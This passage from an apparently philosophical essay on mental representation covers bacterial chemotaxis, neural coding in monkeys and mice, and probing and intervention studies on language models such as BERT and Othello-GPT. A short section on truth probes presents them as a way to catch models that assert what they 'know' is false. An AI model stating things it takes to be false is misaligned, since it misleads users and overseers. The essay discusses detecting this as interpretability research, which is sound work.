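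At the other end of the pathway, Nakamura, Fukuoka and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System*, recorded two motors on the same cell. Since CheY-P reaches both motors, their shared behavior shows how much they respond to the pathway. The researchers estimated that each motor's state carries at least 0.1 to 0.4 bits of information about the molecules upstream, and at most 0.5 to 0.8 bits. In mutants without the enzymes that adjust the methyl groups, the upper estimate fell below 0.2 bits. This information is about the inside of the cell; some of it may be shared noise, and not all of it concerns food.

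Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, modelled how cells navigate shallow gradients. In their models, how well a cell navigates depends on just two flows of information, one from the surroundings to the cell's internal state and one from that state, through swimming, to what the cell senses next. Details such as the receptors' sensitivity matter only through their effect on these flows. If the internal state affects swimming too strongly, however, the cell navigates badly even though both flows are high.

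### Information that matters for survival

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert offer a way to separate useful information from useless information. They define *semantic information* as the information a system needs about its environment to keep itself in existence. The definition relies on a *viability function*, which measures how well the system maintains itself (*The Physics of Life*, 2025).

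1. Let the system run in its environment, and record its viability, V.
2. Start again, but scramble some of the correlation between the system and its environment, leaving each the same in other respects.
3. Record the new viability, V′. The loss, V − V′, shows how much the scrambled correlation mattered.
4. Repeat this with different amounts and kinds of scrambling. The semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that can remain without any loss of viability.

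If we replaced an *E. coli* cell's CheY-P levels with a recording from another cell, its motors would switch as often as before, but no longer at the right times. The cell would find less food in a gradient of aspartate, but would lose nothing in a gradient of α-methyl-aspartate, which provides no food. The same correlation therefore counts as semantic information only in the aspartate gradient.

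*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the definition to a simulated forager by adding noise to its sensor. The noise removed some correlations without affecting the forager's viability, which declined only when the noise passed a certain level. Only part of the original information had therefore mattered for viability.

This definition makes useful information measurable, and it doesn't require a history of selection, so it would apply to Swampman from his first moment. But it seems too broad as an account of representation. Hurricanes last longer over warm water, so if we scrambled the correlation between where hurricanes are and where the sea is warm, they would die out sooner. By this definition, a hurricane's position would carry semantic information about the sea's temperature, although nothing in the hurricane uses its position as a signal.

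The definition doesn't explain error either. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a particular state's content by the probabilities it gives to states of the environment, once scrambling has removed the correlations that don't matter. As with Skyrms's vector, a state that gives food a 90% probability is not false when there is no food.

### Is a causal description enough?

The five steps from aspartate to the motors were described without mentioning content. One could argue that they explain everything the bacterium does, just as the sequence from finger to bullet explains everything a rifle does. The philosophers Martin Mahner and Mario Bunge hold that a chemical process is not a signal that carries a message. Maynard Smith replies that if sound waves and electric currents can carry messages, molecules can too. His reply shows that molecules *could* carry messages, but not that describing them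 this way explains anything.

The bacterium differs from the rifle because its success depends on how CheY-P relates to the surroundings, as well as on what CheY-P does to the motors. A rifle's bullet leaves the barrel whatever moves the firing pin. If something other than the receptors controls CheY-P, however, the cell no longer reaches food, even though the motors still turn. In Shea's terms, reaching food is a robust outcome that selection has stabilised, and CheY-P's correlation with the surroundings helps to explain it.

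A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that *correlation* is what explains it. The law that Das and ten Wolde found partly supports this reply. They describe the cell's internal state as a representation, but their equations contain only amounts of information, not truth or falsity. Stephen Mann argues instead that such work in microbiology is best understood in terms of function. The experiments alone can't settle the matter, because both sides accept the measurements.

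The methyl groups provide a better argument for content. Godfrey-Smith (2012) suggests in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* that we can think of memory as messages from an earlier self to a later one. The methyl groups on *E. coli*'s receptors keep a trace of the attractant concentration a few seconds ago, while the attractant now bound to them reflects the present concentration. CheA's activity depends on the difference. This is much like Shea's charging device, which subtracts its own position from the charger's. If we say that one state represents the past concentration and another the present one, we can explain why it makes sense for the cell to combine them as it does, and why a cell with faulty methylation swims badly even when its receptors and motors work.

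It therefore seems reasonable to count these states as very simple representations, though the label matters little. CheY-P has essentially one use, controlling the motors, so we learn little from its content that we couldn't learn from its correlations and effects. Someone who thinks a representation must be available for more than one purpose can exclude CheY-P without disputing any of the biology.

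## Neural codes

In a swimming bacterium, CheY-P acts directly on the motors, so we know what responds to the signal. In a brain, one neuron may send signals to thousands of others, and researchers usually know more about what makes it fire than about what its firing does. When they say that a neuron *encodes* a stimulus, they may mean only that its firing correlates with the stimulus, or they may also mean that the brain uses this correlation.

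### Tuning curves and decoding

A *tuning curve* plots a neuron's average firing rate against some feature of the stimulus, such as its direction of motion. More than 90% of the neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex are sensitive to direction. One of them might fire fastest when something moves right, its *preferred direction*, and slowest when something moves left.

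*Decoding* means inferring the stimulus from the firing. Suppose an MT neuron fires at least 20 times on 80% of trials with rightward movement and on 10% of trials with leftward movement. If both directions are equally common and the neuron fires at least 20 times, the probability that the movement was rightward is 89%. If the experimenter shows leftward movement nine times as often, that probability falls to 47%. A decoder therefore relies on facts about the experiment that are not in the spikes, such as how often each direction is shown.

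Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, measured how well the firing of single MT neurons indicates the direction of motion. Monkeys watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together in one direction while the rest moved at random, and reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. The researchers matched the position and speed of the dots to the neuron they were recording. They then imagined an observer who compares that neuron's spikes with those of a second neuron, identical except that it prefers the opposite direction. The observer chooses the direction preferred by the neuron that fired more. For one typical neuron, this observer would have been right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together. The monkey needed 6.1% to be right as often, which was not significantly different. For 76% of the 60 neurons, the observer's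 threshold and the monkey's were within a factor of two.

MT therefore contains enough information to account for the monkeys' judgements, but this doesn't show that the judgements depend on that information. If one neuron does about as well as the monkey, either the monkey doesn't use much of the information in its many other MT neurons or those neurons share most of their noise.

### Carrying information, being usable and being used

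Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers think about representation. At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a form the system could use, or both. At the third, the state must affect what happens downstream.

They give the identity of an object in the retina's output as an example of useful information in a form that is hard to use. If the brain can identify a cat by sight, the retina's output must already contain the information needed to do so, because later stages of vision can't add information about the cat that the eye did not supply. But the same cat produces very different retinal patterns from different distances and angles, and no simple rule separates all of them from the patterns that dogs produce.

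Researchers usually test whether information is in a usable form with a *linear decoder*, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Suppose it matters to an animal whether exactly one of two cells is active. A linear decoder cannot detect this from the two cells, because if silence doesn't pass the threshold and each cell alone does, both together must pass it too. Now add two more cells, one that fires when only the first is active and another that fires when only the second is. The sum of their activity gives the answer. The extra cells add no information, but they make the existing information much easier to use.

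Later stages of vision do something like this on a much larger scale. In the inferotemporal cortex, near the end of the visual pathway for recognising objects, a linear decoder can extract facts about objects that it couldn't extract from the retina. Whether information is usable still depends on the user, just as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key. Baker and colleagues note that, by a generous standard, a person's retina represents objects for that person because their brain contains the necessary decoder. But the cells that receive the retina's output respond to patterns of light and contrast, so on a theory on which representation depends on the immediate consumer, the retina doesn't represent objects such as cats.

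The first level also cannot account for error. Someone who puts on glasses that reverse left and right will reach to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual system carries just as much information as before about where the cup is. To explain the mistake, we have to consider how the brain uses that information.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and point out that the third excludes some states that matter for learning. For example, a person might memorise a sentence in a foreign language by its sound but be able to use it only after learning the language. Researchers also mean different things by "representation". Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, received answers from 102 researchers who study place cells or decode brain scans. Nearly all agreed that a neural representation involves brain activity and something in the environment,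 but they variously described the activity as pointing to that thing, carrying information about it, encoding it or mapping it. It is much easier to show that a state carries information than that the brain uses it. When Baker and colleagues polled visitors to their conference poster, some said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and nobody said the reverse.

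### Stimulating motion-sensitive neurons

Salzman, Britten and Newsome tested whether monkeys use the information in MT by changing the activity there during the same task. Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to prefer the same direction, so a weak current through an electrode can excite a group with similar preferences. The researchers applied the current on a random half of the trials, while the dots were moving. If the monkey's judgement depended on these neurons, stimulating ones that preferred rightward movement should have made the monkey report rightward movement more often.

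They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. Stimulation had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it biased the monkey's choices towards the neurons' preferred direction. In one example, the effect was as large as if another 7.7% of the dots had moved in that direction, and in another, 20.1%.

Two further results suggest that the current changed the signal about motion and did not simply move the monkey's eyes. The required eye movements varied widely between experiments and were not systematically related to a particular direction of motion. The effect also shrank greatly or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, found that stimulation also changes how quickly monkeys decide.

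Damage to MT also made the task harder. After researchers injected a toxin into MT on one side of a monkey's brain, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots to move together, but only on the opposite side of its visual field. It could still judge the orientation of a stationary pattern there as well as before. With practice, its performance returned to normal within a week. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* describes similar compensation, at two time scales, after researchers inactivated a different area. So the brain may have been using a region even if disabling it has no lasting effect.

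The stimulation experiment is good evidence that monkeys use MT's signals, but it doesn't settle exactly what those signals represent. Many MT neurons are also sensitive to depth, so a neuron might signal *rightward motion* or *rightward motion nearby*, and both signals would have the same effect in the dot task. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* distinguishes these possibilities using an image of a transparent rotating cylinder, whose front and back surfaces move in opposite directions. Because the image always contains both rightward and leftward motion, boosting a signal for rightward motion regardless of depth should not change which way the cylinder seems to turn. Stimulation did change the monkeys' reports, mostly in the direction predicted by the neurons' combined preference for motion and depth. At least some groups of MT neurons therefore contribute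 information about the combination of motion and depth.

### Activating place cells

For a long time, the evidence that place cells guide a rat's or mouse's behaviour was mostly correlational. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested this claim directly in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*.

Mice with their heads held still ran on a wheel to move along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, they had to stop between about 160 and 179 cm, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. The trial failed if they licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the wall at the end. The researchers had modified cells in the hippocampus so that active cells glowed and a laser could make chosen cells fire. They recorded about 600 cells in each session and found that roughly a quarter had a preferred place on the track. Then, whenever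 a mouse passed 105 cm, they stimulated cells that normally fired in the reward zone, cells that normally fired near the start, or cells with no preferred place.

| Cells stimulated at 105 cm | Licking at that point | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-zone cells | Increased | Decreased |
| Start-zone cells | No increase | Increased |
| Cells with no preferred place | No increase | No significant change |

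In the reward-zone sessions, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded on average, and each responded less strongly than it would have naturally. More cells responded when the researchers targeted cells with no preferred place, so the licking did not result from general excitement in the hippocampus.

A natural interpretation is that reward-zone cells represent the reward zone, and that the laser made them misrepresent where the mouse was. But the cells might instead signal something like *lick now*. Robinson and colleagues accept that one or two of the active cells in each session may have responded to reward rather than place, and the laser probably excited some cells they could not see.

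The start-zone cells provide better evidence that the signals concern location. A mouse may keep track of its position partly by adding up how far it has run. If so, and if stimulation at 105 cm resets its estimate to 35 cm, it will expect the reward zone to be about 135 cm further on, which is past the end of the track. What it sees along the way should correct the error, but perhaps not completely. This would explain why mice tended to run too far even after the laser stopped, and Robinson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. A signal that meant *keep running* could explain this result only if its effect continued after the signal ended.

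### From place cells to maps

These results show that mice use the correlation between place cells and places, but not that they use a structural correspondence, which would require the brain to rely on how activity in one place cell leads to activity in another.

Evidence that animals plan routes while standing still would help to show that they use the relations between place cells. Suppose a rat at A can reach food at D through B, or by a longer path through E and F. While the rat rests, activity might spread from the cell for A to the cell for B and then to D, and separately through E and F. If the first sequence reaches D sooner, the rat can choose the shorter path without trying either. We could test this by weakening the connection between the cells for A and B while leaving each cell firing in its usual place. If the rat then chose the longer path, we would have good reason to think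 that it had used the relation between the cells. A theory based only on each cell's correlation with a place wouldn't predict this change.

Researchers have recorded place cells firing in sequences that do not match an animal's current path, and have linked these sequences to memory. According to Baker and colleagues, some researchers interpret certain sequences as imagined routes through parts of a maze that a mouse has never visited. However, a sequence that matches a route might help store a memory without helping the animal choose where to go. Robinson and colleagues found that stimulating place cells suppressed other place cells, while stimulating cells with no preferred place did not. This suggests that place cells interact as a network, but it does not yet suggest that the animal uses that network to plan.

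Offline planning would also affect what the cells represent. Suppose the cell for D fires while the rat is resting at A and planning a route. If its firing always meant *I am at D*, every plan would be full of errors. It would make more sense to say that the cell stands for D, and that the rest of the system determines whether its firing concerns where the rat is or where it could go. Piccinini's definition of a structural representation requires that it be able to guide behaviour even when what it represents is not activating it.

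### Whose code is it?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks that talk of codes confuses the scientist's point of view with the animal's. He sets out his argument in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019) and answers several critics in *Neural coding* (2019). The argument has three main parts.

A scientist can learn about a stimulus from a neuron's spikes only because the scientist already knows the experimental set-up. As Brette writes in the blog series *What is computational neuroscience?*, this information is available only to an observer who can see both the stimulus and the activity and knows how they correspond. The animal has only the activity, so it could not tell if something else had caused the same spikes.

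Secondly, a code needs a reader. If a later part of the brain interprets the spikes, it must already be able to represent both the spikes and what they stand for, and we then need to explain how that part represents anything. Brette quotes other critics who say this leads to an endless series of little interpreters in the head.

Thirdly, activity in a real brain goes round in loops, and an animal's movements constantly change what it senses. Coding instead suggests a chain of command in which the world affects the senses, the senses send messages and the brain issues orders. Brette calls this the "bureaucratic model of the brain".

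Some critics reply that we should ask what the brain, not a scientist, could decode from neural activity. Brette objects that even this is a metaphor, because decoding a message means recovering the original, and a brain doesn't turn its spikes back into a direction of movement. We can keep the idea without the metaphor if we adopt the definition in *Time Is of the Essence* (Cariani and Baker, 2022), where neural codes are the differences in neural activity that the rest of the nervous system uses to do something. On this definition, the heart's cells don't encode running speed just because they fire faster when we run. Neurons in MT qualify because the rest of the nervous system uses differences in their activity, which a tuning curve alone could not show.

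This also answers the argument about readers. The bees that follow a dance do not need to know how dances correspond to nectar, as long as they fly the right way. Similarly, the mechanism that moves a monkey's eyes only has to turn them toward one light when one group of MT neurons fires more, and toward the other light when the opposite group does. The monkey learned to do this because it got a drink when its response matched the dots. Brette is right that a correlation is not automatically information *for* the animal, but learning can make the animal respond appropriately without anything in its head comparing spikes with stimuli.

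The argument about loops is less convincing. Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply that Brette misdescribes the causal claims neuroscientists make, and that breaking a system into parts is a legitimate way to study it. A thermostat and a heated room also form a loop, but we can still discover that the heating responds to the thermostat. Loops do make some correlations ambiguous. For example, a neuron in visual cortex may fire more before a monkey chooses the neuron's preferred direction either because it influenced the choice or because the developing choice influenced it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares recordings made before and after local inactivation to try to separate these possibilities.

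None of this shows that neurons have a fixed code. *Neural Code*, another reply to Brette, argues that the best evidence links neural activity to cognition but does not establish a code that stays the same in all circumstances. A theory of content based on use can accept this, since it only needs a relation stable enough for the animal to have learned or evolved to rely on it.

### What receives a neuron's signal?

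Rosa Cao raised a problem in 2012 for applying a theory like Millikan's to single neurons. If a neuron produces signals, their consumers would seem to be other neurons. But Cao argues that a genuine receiver must be able to gain something from its environment by responding to signals, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. A monkey meets both conditions, because it gets a drink for looking at the right light and could learn to look at the other one. It is much less clear that a neuron does. Its immediate environment consists of other cells and the fluid around them, and whatever it gains or loses there has little to do with which way some dots are moving. Cao concludes that signals between single neurons have little or no content about the outside world, however strongly they correlate with it, and that such content requires the whole organism as the receiver.

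A defender of neural content can say that a part of an animal doesn't have to benefit directly from doing its job. Natural selection shaped the heart because pumping helped the whole animal, and rewards to the whole monkey can likewise shape the connections between its neurons. This weakens the demand that the neuron itself benefit. Cao's question still matters because we can't say what a signal was selected to do without saying what responds to it.

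Baker and colleagues, who include Cao, now propose that the user of a representation is whatever process or entity it feeds into that performs the task in question. For one task, the user of MT's activity may be the next brain area, and for another it may be the whole monkey. The user need not be a little person in the head. But if the user depends on the task, the content may too, so we need a way to decide which tasks matter. We could use Shea's task functions to do this without first identifying a consumer.

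### Does content explain anything?

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that to count a state as a representation, we have to show how it does the *job* of one, not just find something for it to be about. This job description challenge applies even when we know what uses the state. Ramsey thinks that mere detectors usually fail it. A neuron that fires when an edge appears, making another neuron fire, may be just a link in a causal chain, like the firing pin in a rifle. A map passes, because someone can use it in place of the territory to find a route.

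A place-cell network that an animal used for planning would clearly pass as well. MT is a harder case. The stimulation experiment shows that its activity causes certain choices, but a firing pin also has effects without representing anything. Unlike the firing pin, but like CheY-P, MT has activity that must match something, because the monkey succeeds only when that activity matches the dots. Ramsey could still call MT a useful detector rather than a representation. That disagreement would be partly about how much the word "representation" should require, but Ramsey is right that a correlation and a causal effect are not enough by themselves.

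Egan holds that even a state that meets Ramsey's demand has content only as a gloss. In the dot task, a computational theory might describe a mechanism that subtracts the activity of one group of neurons from that of another and moves the eyes according to the sign of the result. The subtraction would be the same if the two groups responded to heat and cold. On Egan's view, we say that one group represents rightward motion in order to connect the calculation to the ability we want to explain.

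Realists reply that the calculation doesn't fully explain why the monkey's choices succeed or fail. On two trials, the "right" group might fire 30 times and the "left" group 20 times, so the monkey looks at the light for rightward motion. The dots move right on the first trial, but on the second they move left and the experimenter's current produces the extra spikes. The calculation and the eye movement are the same on both trials, but the monkey gets a drink only on the first. To explain the difference, we have to mention whether the activity matched the motion of the dots. Piccinini goes further and argues that content is part of a neural state's causal powers, namely its power to track something and so guide behaviour towards it.

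Egan can accept that the match explains why the monkey got its drink, and say that we chose to call it truth because we were interested in motion. But the monkey's reward depended on the direction of the dots, and this shaped how its brain came to use MT, whatever anyone later wanted to explain. A rat looking for food doesn't need an experimenter to set its task. So in these cases the realist seems right that content is more than a gloss.

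The case for realism would be stronger still if animals plan with place cells. When a rat at rest compares two routes, neither route is affecting its senses, so we can't explain its choice just by what it is detecting. We would also have to consider the places its cells stand for and whether the relations between the cells match the paths between those places.

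## What artificial networks encode and use: probing and intervention

When Newsome's group stimulated a monkey's visual cortex, they could only excite whole groups of neighbouring neurons, and they could never repeat a trial exactly. But researchers who study artificial networks can record every activation, set any of them to a new value, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged.

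They still have to work out what the results show. According to Baker and colleagues, people in machine learning commonly call the activity of a hidden layer a "representation of" the network's input, which may mean only that it carries information about the input. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes tests for a stronger claim. Harding divides a network at some layer. The part before it turns an input into an activation vector, and the part after it turns that vector into an output. The layer's activations represent a property of the inputs if they pass three tests:

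1. *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use*: the network uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding thinks of these as building blocks that different theories can develop in their own ways, and not as a complete theory of representation.

### Testing for grammatical number

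Millière and Buckner illustrate the tests with subject-verb agreement. "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, fills in missing words, so researchers can hide a verb and compare the probabilities BERT gives to the singular and plural forms.

To test for information, they train a probe. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used a linear one. At each of BERT's 12 layers, every word has a vector *r* of 768 numbers, and the probe calculates

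P(singular) = σ(θ·r + b)

where θ is a list of 768 weights, b is a constant and σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b on labelled examples, and the researchers then test the probe on new ones. The probes removed nearly all the uncertainty about the number of nouns and verbs at every layer.

Harding points out that a probe's average loss sets a lower limit on the mutual information between the activations and the property being probed. The loss on each example is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. If half the subjects are singular and half are plural, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about grammatical number to begin with. If the probe's average loss is 0.1 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.9 bits of information about number.

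But a high score may be due more to the probe than to the network. BERT's vectors preserve almost everything about a sentence, so a complicated enough classifier could compute the subject's number from them even if BERT hadn't. Many researchers therefore prefer simple probes. They also check whether the same kind of probe can learn labels assigned to words at random, because a probe that can do this can succeed just by memorising. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't extract.

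Even a perfect probing score doesn't show that BERT uses the information the probe decodes. Correlation alone is not enough for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if carrying information were enough, language models would face no special barrier to representing the world.

### Removing and reversing the information

Lasri and colleagues tested for use by erasing what the probe had found. They subtracted the part of each vector that lies along the probe's direction:

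r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

In two dimensions, if the probe reads grammatical number from the first coordinate only, removing its direction turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). The researchers then trained a new probe on the altered vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. BERT then did worse at number agreement, so it had been relying on a linear encoding of number. The researchers also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. The information passes from the noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

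Reversing a property gives stronger evidence than erasing it. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports an intervention that reversed the encoding of number in BERT. BERT got 91.7% of the verbs right before the intervention and 84.6% wrong after it. Almost any serious damage could reduce a model's accuracy to chance, about 50%. For the error rate to be as high as 84.6%, BERT must still have been selecting verbs systematically, but for the opposite number.

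Harding therefore requires the output to change *in an expected way*. Suppose BERT gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing information about grammatical number changes these to 50% each, we have evidence that BERT was using that information. If BERT instead switches to "was" and "were" but still gives the singular a higher probability, we don't have that evidence, even if its performance gets worse.

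Interventions can also have side effects. Suppose BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", and an intervention on number removes this preference. The same change to the vector might also have disrupted BERT's encoding of how the words fit together, so that it no longer identified "man" as the subject. Harding's ideal intervention would leave every other property unchanged, but some overlap between the encodings is unavoidable if a vector encodes more properties than it has dimensions. In practice, researchers can probe for the properties that seem most relevant and check that these have changed little. They can also compare the intervention's effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

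An intervention with no effect is also hard to interpret. In a sentence like "The boys who are singing ___", the embedded verb "are" shows that the subject is plural. Altering the subject's vector in such sentences did not make BERT choose the wrong verb, and neither did altering the embedded verb's vector as well, because the vectors of other words also encoded the subject's number. A researcher who altered only the subject's vector might have wrongly concluded that BERT doesn't use number to choose the verb.

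### Diagnosing an error

The third test concerns the model's mistakes. Suppose BERT continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether the probe reads the subject as plural. If it does, we change the activations until the probe reads the subject as singular, without changing anything else. If BERT now chooses "is", we have some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject's number and that this caused the mistake. If the probe already read the subject as singular before any change, the mistake probably arose later, when BERT used the information.

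Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) found in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* that both BERT and people make more agreement errors in nonsensical sentences, especially if a noun of the other number comes between the subject and verb. Nonsense affected BERT more than it affected people. The diagnostic test could show whether nonsense disturbs BERT's encoding of number or only how BERT uses that encoding.

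But the test can't establish what counts as a mistake. Harding stipulates the task, and the outputs that do well at it determine which activations are correct. Millière and Buckner add that without some theory of what a state is for, we can't distinguish a representation from a mere link in a causal chain. For example, an activation might mean *the subject is plural* or *use a plural verb*, and reversing it would change the verb in either case. BERT encodes number separately in nouns and verbs, which makes *the subject is plural* more plausible for the early state of the noun, but the three tests alone don't provide this argument, which depends on how the mechanism works. Harding accepts that if two properties are too closely correlated to separate, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

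Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four jointly sufficient conditions for representation, none of which tests for misrepresentation. Yetman asks only that a state enable *robust* behaviour, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. Someone who always aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round will robustly get lost, but they still have a map of Toronto. This is right about the map, but the mapmaker settled which way round it goes, and nobody has done this for a network's activations. If we ignore success, it is hard to see why an activation means *singular* and not *plural*.

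*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes another way to assign content. We start with a simple algorithm whose variables we understand, then check that changing a state of the network has the same effects as changing the matching variable. If the variable stands for whether two faces show the same expression, we assign that content to the matching state. This seems to allow for error when the match is close but imperfect, because the state can then sometimes have the value for *same* when the variable would have the value for *different*. But we still have to explain why the algorithm, and not the network's actual behaviour, sets the standard for correctness.

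### A board inside the network

Grammatical number is a property of text, but researchers have used the same methods to ask whether a model trained on symbols can represent what the symbols describe. The best-known case uses Othello, a game in which two players put discs on a board and capture each other's by surrounding them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game from a list of the previous moves, without giving it the board or the rules.

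Probes could nevertheless read from the network's activations which discs were on which squares. Linear probes did badly when Li's team trained them to tell black discs from white ones, but they worked well when Neel Nanda and colleagues later trained them to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This encoding makes sense for a network that has to predict both players' moves, because it can apply the same procedure on every turn. The results also show that a probe can fail because the researcher has trained it to detect the wrong property.

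To test whether the network used its encoding of the board, the researchers changed the activations so that the probe classified one square as holding the other player's disc. The network then predicted moves that would have been legal on the altered board. Its predictions therefore depended on that encoding and not just on which moves tend to follow one another in the game records.

Later work limits what we can conclude from this. Millière and Buckner report evidence that Othello-GPT has no single consistent procedure for keeping track of the board. It seems to combine many local rules, some of which conflict, into a prediction that is usually right. There is also no evidence that it simulates possible sequences of moves before predicting a move. Its representations of individual squares still seem to pass the tests of information and use, but a network can represent squares without a general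 model of how the game works.

### Places, dates and capitals

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave models trained on ordinary text, such as Llama-2, the names of places and events. They then trained linear probes to predict the places' coordinates and the events' dates from the models' activations. The probes also worked for names they hadn't been trained on. As Williams describes, the activity along certain dimensions followed the order of events, so an event's value fell between those of earlier and later ones. Abdou and colleagues had earlier compared the encodings of colour words in BERT and two related models to a standard three-dimensional map of colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match.

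These tests measure only information, and, as Williams warned, the match with the world may be a by-product of a match with something else. For example, writers often mention neighbouring towns together, so a model that encoded only which names occur together would end up with something like a map. The statistics of the text would still explain its predictions more directly than geography does.

In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen and colleagues tested whether two language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, use their encodings of space. Altering the encodings affected both how well the models predicted words and how well they did on a task that required geographical knowledge, so the models do use them. But the result doesn't fully answer Williams's objection, because altering a record of which names occur together might have had the same effects. It would help to test towns that are close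 together but rarely appear in the same text, and towns that are far apart but often do.

Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied how models recall capital cities, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023). Researchers had known for a decade that relations between words can correspond to differences between vectors. If we take a simple language model's vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen". Merullo's team found that some models do similar arithmetic on their own. When a model has to name the capital of Poland, one of its later layers adds a vector that turns the encoding of Poland into one that produces "Warsaw". The model produces "Beijing" if the researchers add the same vector while it is processing China.

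This comes closer to an exploited structural correspondence than a map that only a probe can read does, because the network itself gets from country to capital by a step that works for many countries. Mallory argues that the attention mechanism in language models is important for a similar reason, because it calculates how close pairs of vectors are, so the relations between vectors can affect what the model does next. However, the models used the mechanism for capitals when recalling facts they had learned in training, but not when they only had to copy the answer from the prompt.

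### Predicting orbits without mechanics

A model can also predict something well without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict new orbits accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, since the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them.

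The network did badly. When the researchers searched for a simple formula that fitted its predictions, they found one that made no physical sense, and they got different formulas from different samples of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks rather than Newton's law.

The experiment shows that accurate prediction is weak evidence about which structure a network has learned. To find out, we need to give the network a new task that only one of the candidate structures would help with. The network may well have states that represent a planet's position or speed. Kepler, after all, represented facts about the planets when he predicted their orbits from the shapes of their paths, long before Newton explained them. The network also had narrow training and was much smaller than current language models, so we can't infer that those models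 have learned no physics.

### Does a truth probe detect truth?

If we could reliably tell from a model's activations whether it takes a statement to be true, that would help us catch models that say things they "know" to be false. Several groups have trained probes to do this using lists of true and false statements, and the probes did well on similar statements. But when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on negated versions of the statements, the probes did worse than chance.

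This is the disjunction problem in practice. Suppose we train a probe only on sentences like those in the first two rows of this table.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do people often say it? | Does it pair a city with its own country? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | No |

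All three properties fit the training data perfectly, so we can't tell from the probe's score which one it detects. The last two rows distinguish them. A probe for truth would get both right. A probe for what people often say would call both false and get about half of all negations right. A probe for whether the city goes with the country would get every negation wrong.

Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes had learned something like "is a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia". That would explain results near chance, but to explain results below chance we need something more like the last column.

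Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) give a more precise explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found two relevant directions in the activations of several language models. We can simplify their result by writing t = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. One direction tracks t, and the other tracks t × p. A probe that mixes the two in amounts *a* and *b* gives each statement the score

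a·t + b·t·p

For affirmative statements the score is (a + b)t, so a probe trained only on these will succeed as long as a + b is positive. For negated statements the score is (a − b)t, so the probe gets all of them wrong if b is larger than a. Training on both kinds of statement removes this problem.

But it doesn't rule out that the better probe detects what people commonly assert. Truth and common opinion differ on popular misconceptions, such as that the colour red makes bulls angry. Suppose the probe classifies this statement as true. The model has misrepresented a fact about bulls if the direction represents truth, but it has made no mistake if the direction represents common opinion. Both interpretations fit the result, just as *cow* and *cow or horse in the dark* both fit the farmer's brain state. We could train another probe on data that include misconceptions, but it might then detect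 what experts or careful writers assert. More varied data rule out only the alternatives we have thought of.

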